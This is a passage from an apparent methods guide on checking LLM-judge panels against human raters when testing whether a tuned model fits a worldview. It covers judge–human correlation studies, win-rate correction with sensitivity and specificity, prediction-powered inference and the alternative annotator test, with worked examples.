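| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no number of these judges would match one person on the first two criteria. For hallucinations the shortfall is tiny, so an averaged panel is nearly as good as one extra human rater. But an averaged panel is a poor substitute for a panel of people, because averaging does not remove the errors that the judges share. Here the judges' shared pattern of scores differed from the human pattern.

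Training did not correct that pattern either. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human ratings of the medical answers. Before training, the models' scores varied only about a third as much as the human scores, and afterwards they varied slightly more. The models had learned to use the whole scale, but their correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. At most 3.5% of the change in their scores, measured by squared size, was in the direction of the human ratings.

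Showing a trained model some human-rated examples while it judged worked somewhat better, giving a correlation of 0.18, but Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on only one model. Rescaling the scores afterwards did not produce the same gain. For a worldview panel, it is worth trying a few labelled pairs in the prompt, as long as the tester leaves those pairs out of the check against human raters.

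### How far this applies to worldviews

None of these judges assessed fit to a value statement, and judges may be weaker in Indian languages than in English. The gap also varied by language, with the correlation between two judges exceeding that between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. A tester therefore can't apply the figure of 58 to 66% as a discount to another panel.

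The reason for the disagreement may carry over, however. In examples from the health questions, the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people gave weight to whether patients could afford the treatment and whether the answer reassured them. The judges and the people differed over what matters, which is what a worldview test is about. A panel might reward the repair model for listing every spare part, while volunteers at the workshop care more about whether the owner will feel able to try the repair.

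A written statement may reduce such differences by specifying what judges and people should look for. In the small EigenBench experiment on kindness, which used detailed criteria, the models were somewhat closer to people than the people were to one another.

### Human checks on behaviour and ideology

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, compared a model judge with a larger group of people for its *Alignment Leaderboard*. The leaderboard grades conversations from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and resisting manipulation. Three models scored about 450 conversations, and 50 participants evaluated a sample of responses. The participants' scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude Opus 4.5's, and 84% of them were within one point of the model's.

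Claude agreed better with people than with the other two judges (0.77 with GPT-5.2 and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro), which is the opposite of the pattern in the Indian data. The conversations ranged from excellent behaviour to severe failures, which makes high correlations easier to reach. A tuned model and its starting model usually differ much less. If the Prolific scores were averages across several participants, they were also easier for Claude to match than one person's scores would be.

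The judge was less reliable on individual criteria. Prolific measured agreement on these with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. F1 was 0.66 for signs of good behaviour but only 0.33 for signs of failure. Prolific attributes the lower score to the rarity of failures. Claude's average score was also 0.39 points higher than the participants', which matters when a conversation needs a 4 to pass.

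The project *llm pluralism* deals more directly with worldviews. It has a model adopt several ideological personas and rate answers to contested questions in each, and it includes a study to compare those ratings with people's. The first full run covered 18 prompts and three answering models. The ratings leaned progressive under every persona, which may mean the persona prompts did not fully override the model's own outlook.

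The human study collects data on the divide between religious and secular raters but combines them with data on other divides in the analysis, so it cannot show whether a religious persona judges as religious people do. Someone testing a Catholic model would need to know this. With 18 prompts, it would also be hard to tell whether a disagreement between the persona and human raters came from a poor persona or an unusual set of questions.

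### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If people label some of the pairs, the tester can estimate the panel's error rates and correct the win rate. Treat the panel's majority verdict as a single judge, and leave ties aside. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the tuned model when people prefer it, and specificity is how often the judge picks the starting model when people prefer that one. Then

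corrected win rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose the tuned model's observed win rate is 65%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50. The corrected win rate is (0.65 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.30, or 50%. For example, if people compare 100 pairs, they prefer the tuned model in 50 and the original model in the other 50. The judge picks the tuned model in 40 of the first 50 pairs and 25 of the second 50, so the tuned model gets 65 wins even though people prefer the two models equally often.

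The same judge would understate the effect of very successful tuning. If people preferred the tuned model in 90% of pairs, the judge would pick it in only 77% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). This judge overstates the win rate when the true rate is below about 71% and understates it when the true rate is above that.

Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree on each verdict or have a rule for resolving their disagreements. When a worldview has rival schools, the tester can calculate a separate correction for each, since the same judge may have high specificity by one school's standards and low specificity by another's.

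### The cost in certainty

The correction adds uncertainty because the tester only estimates the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed win rate over n pairs and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ pairs in which people preferred the starting model, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ pairs in which they preferred the tuned one. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the denominator, which is 0.30² in the example and makes the standard error more than three times what it would be without the division.

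Suppose the judge assessed 400 pairs and people labelled another 100, 50 for each side. The uncorrected win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The corrected rate of 50% has a margin of about 33 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would only reduce that margin to about 30 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

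The correction adds much less uncertainty when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so the formula divided by 0.84 instead of 0.30. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviews, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates for those pairs.

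A judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler also found a case in which using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Error rates measured on one tuned model may therefore be useless for the next, even with the same panel and value statement.

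Which pairs people label also matters. If they label only the pairs that split the panel, rather than a random sample, the panel will look worse than it is and the correction will be too large. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests statistical methods both on labels for randomly chosen items and on labels for only the suspicious or borderline items, which it calls the realistic case.

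### How much human labelling a judge can save

In the example, the tester would have done better to ignore the judge and use only the 100 human labels. If people labelled a random sample, those labels give a win rate of 50% with a margin of error of about 10 points.

One more efficient way to combine the two sources is to subtract the judge's average error on the labelled pairs from its win rate on the other pairs. If the judge prefers the tuned model in 65% of the labelled pairs and people prefer it in 50%, the tester subtracts 15 points. A refined version, called prediction-powered inference, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with human verdicts.

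| Method | Win rate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 400 verdicts, uncorrected | 65% | 5 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 33 |
| 100 human verdicts alone | 50% | 10 |
| Best weighted combination | 50% | 9 |

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted combination, provided that the verdicts are binary, people label a random sample, and the method uses only the verdicts and not the content of the questions. They express the benefit as a multiple of the human labels:

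greatest possible multiple = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.10, so combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts gives at most the precision of 111 human labels alone, however many pairs the judge assesses.

Their main result is that the multiple cannot exceed two if the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. They were thinking of exams, where this condition means the judge is no better than the model it is marking. In a paired test, the score is the win rate. If people prefer the tuned model in 75% of pairs and the judge agrees with people on 70%, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

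When agreement is higher than the win rate, the formula still applies but the limit of two does not. If people are evenly split between the two models and a judge agrees with them 85% of the time whichever model they prefer, the multiple is 1.96. At 90% agreement it is 2.8. In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found multiples above two only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Checking fit to a clear value statement may be easier than writing an answer that fits it, so a good panel could save more, but the tester needs human labels to find out whether it does.

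### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues devised the alternative annotator test for testers who only want to know whether a judge is as good as another human rater. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The tester leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge or that person better matches the others.

Suppose three workshop volunteers each judge 100 pairs, and the tester compares the judge with the first volunteer by how well each matches the other two. The judge does at least as well as the volunteer on 84 pairs, and the volunteer does at least as well as the judge on 90, counting ties for both, so the judge is 6 points behind. Because human labels are expensive, Calderon and colleagues allow the judge to be behind by up to 20 points if the people are experts, 15 if they are skilled and 10 if they are crowd workers. A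 statistical test then checks whether the true gap is reliably smaller than the allowance. The tester repeats this for each volunteer, and the judge passes if the gap is reliably smaller for at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of labels. At least one model passed on nine of the sets with some form of prompt. In the main experiment, however, every model failed on MT-Bench, the set most like paired judging, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time. The models may have failed partly for lack of data, since each comparison had only about two raters.

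Results also varied within a task. When models rated emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria, many of which required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A panel could likewise apply one rule in a value statement well and another badly, so the tester should run the test separately for each rule.

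A judge can also pass without reading the answers. In one set of ratings, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass, as Calderon and colleagues point out. If people prefer the tuned model in 90% of pairs, a judge that always picks it could pass too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer verdicts more weight, which addresses the same problem as kappa.

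*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. This version of the test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 sets of labels. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when the researchers picked the best of five prompting methods for each case after seeing the results. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what a tester can expect.

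They also warn that a judge can pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group. About 100 items with at least three labels each are often enough. A tester who wants to check a panel against two rival schools of the same worldview would therefore need about 600 human verdicts, 300 from each school.
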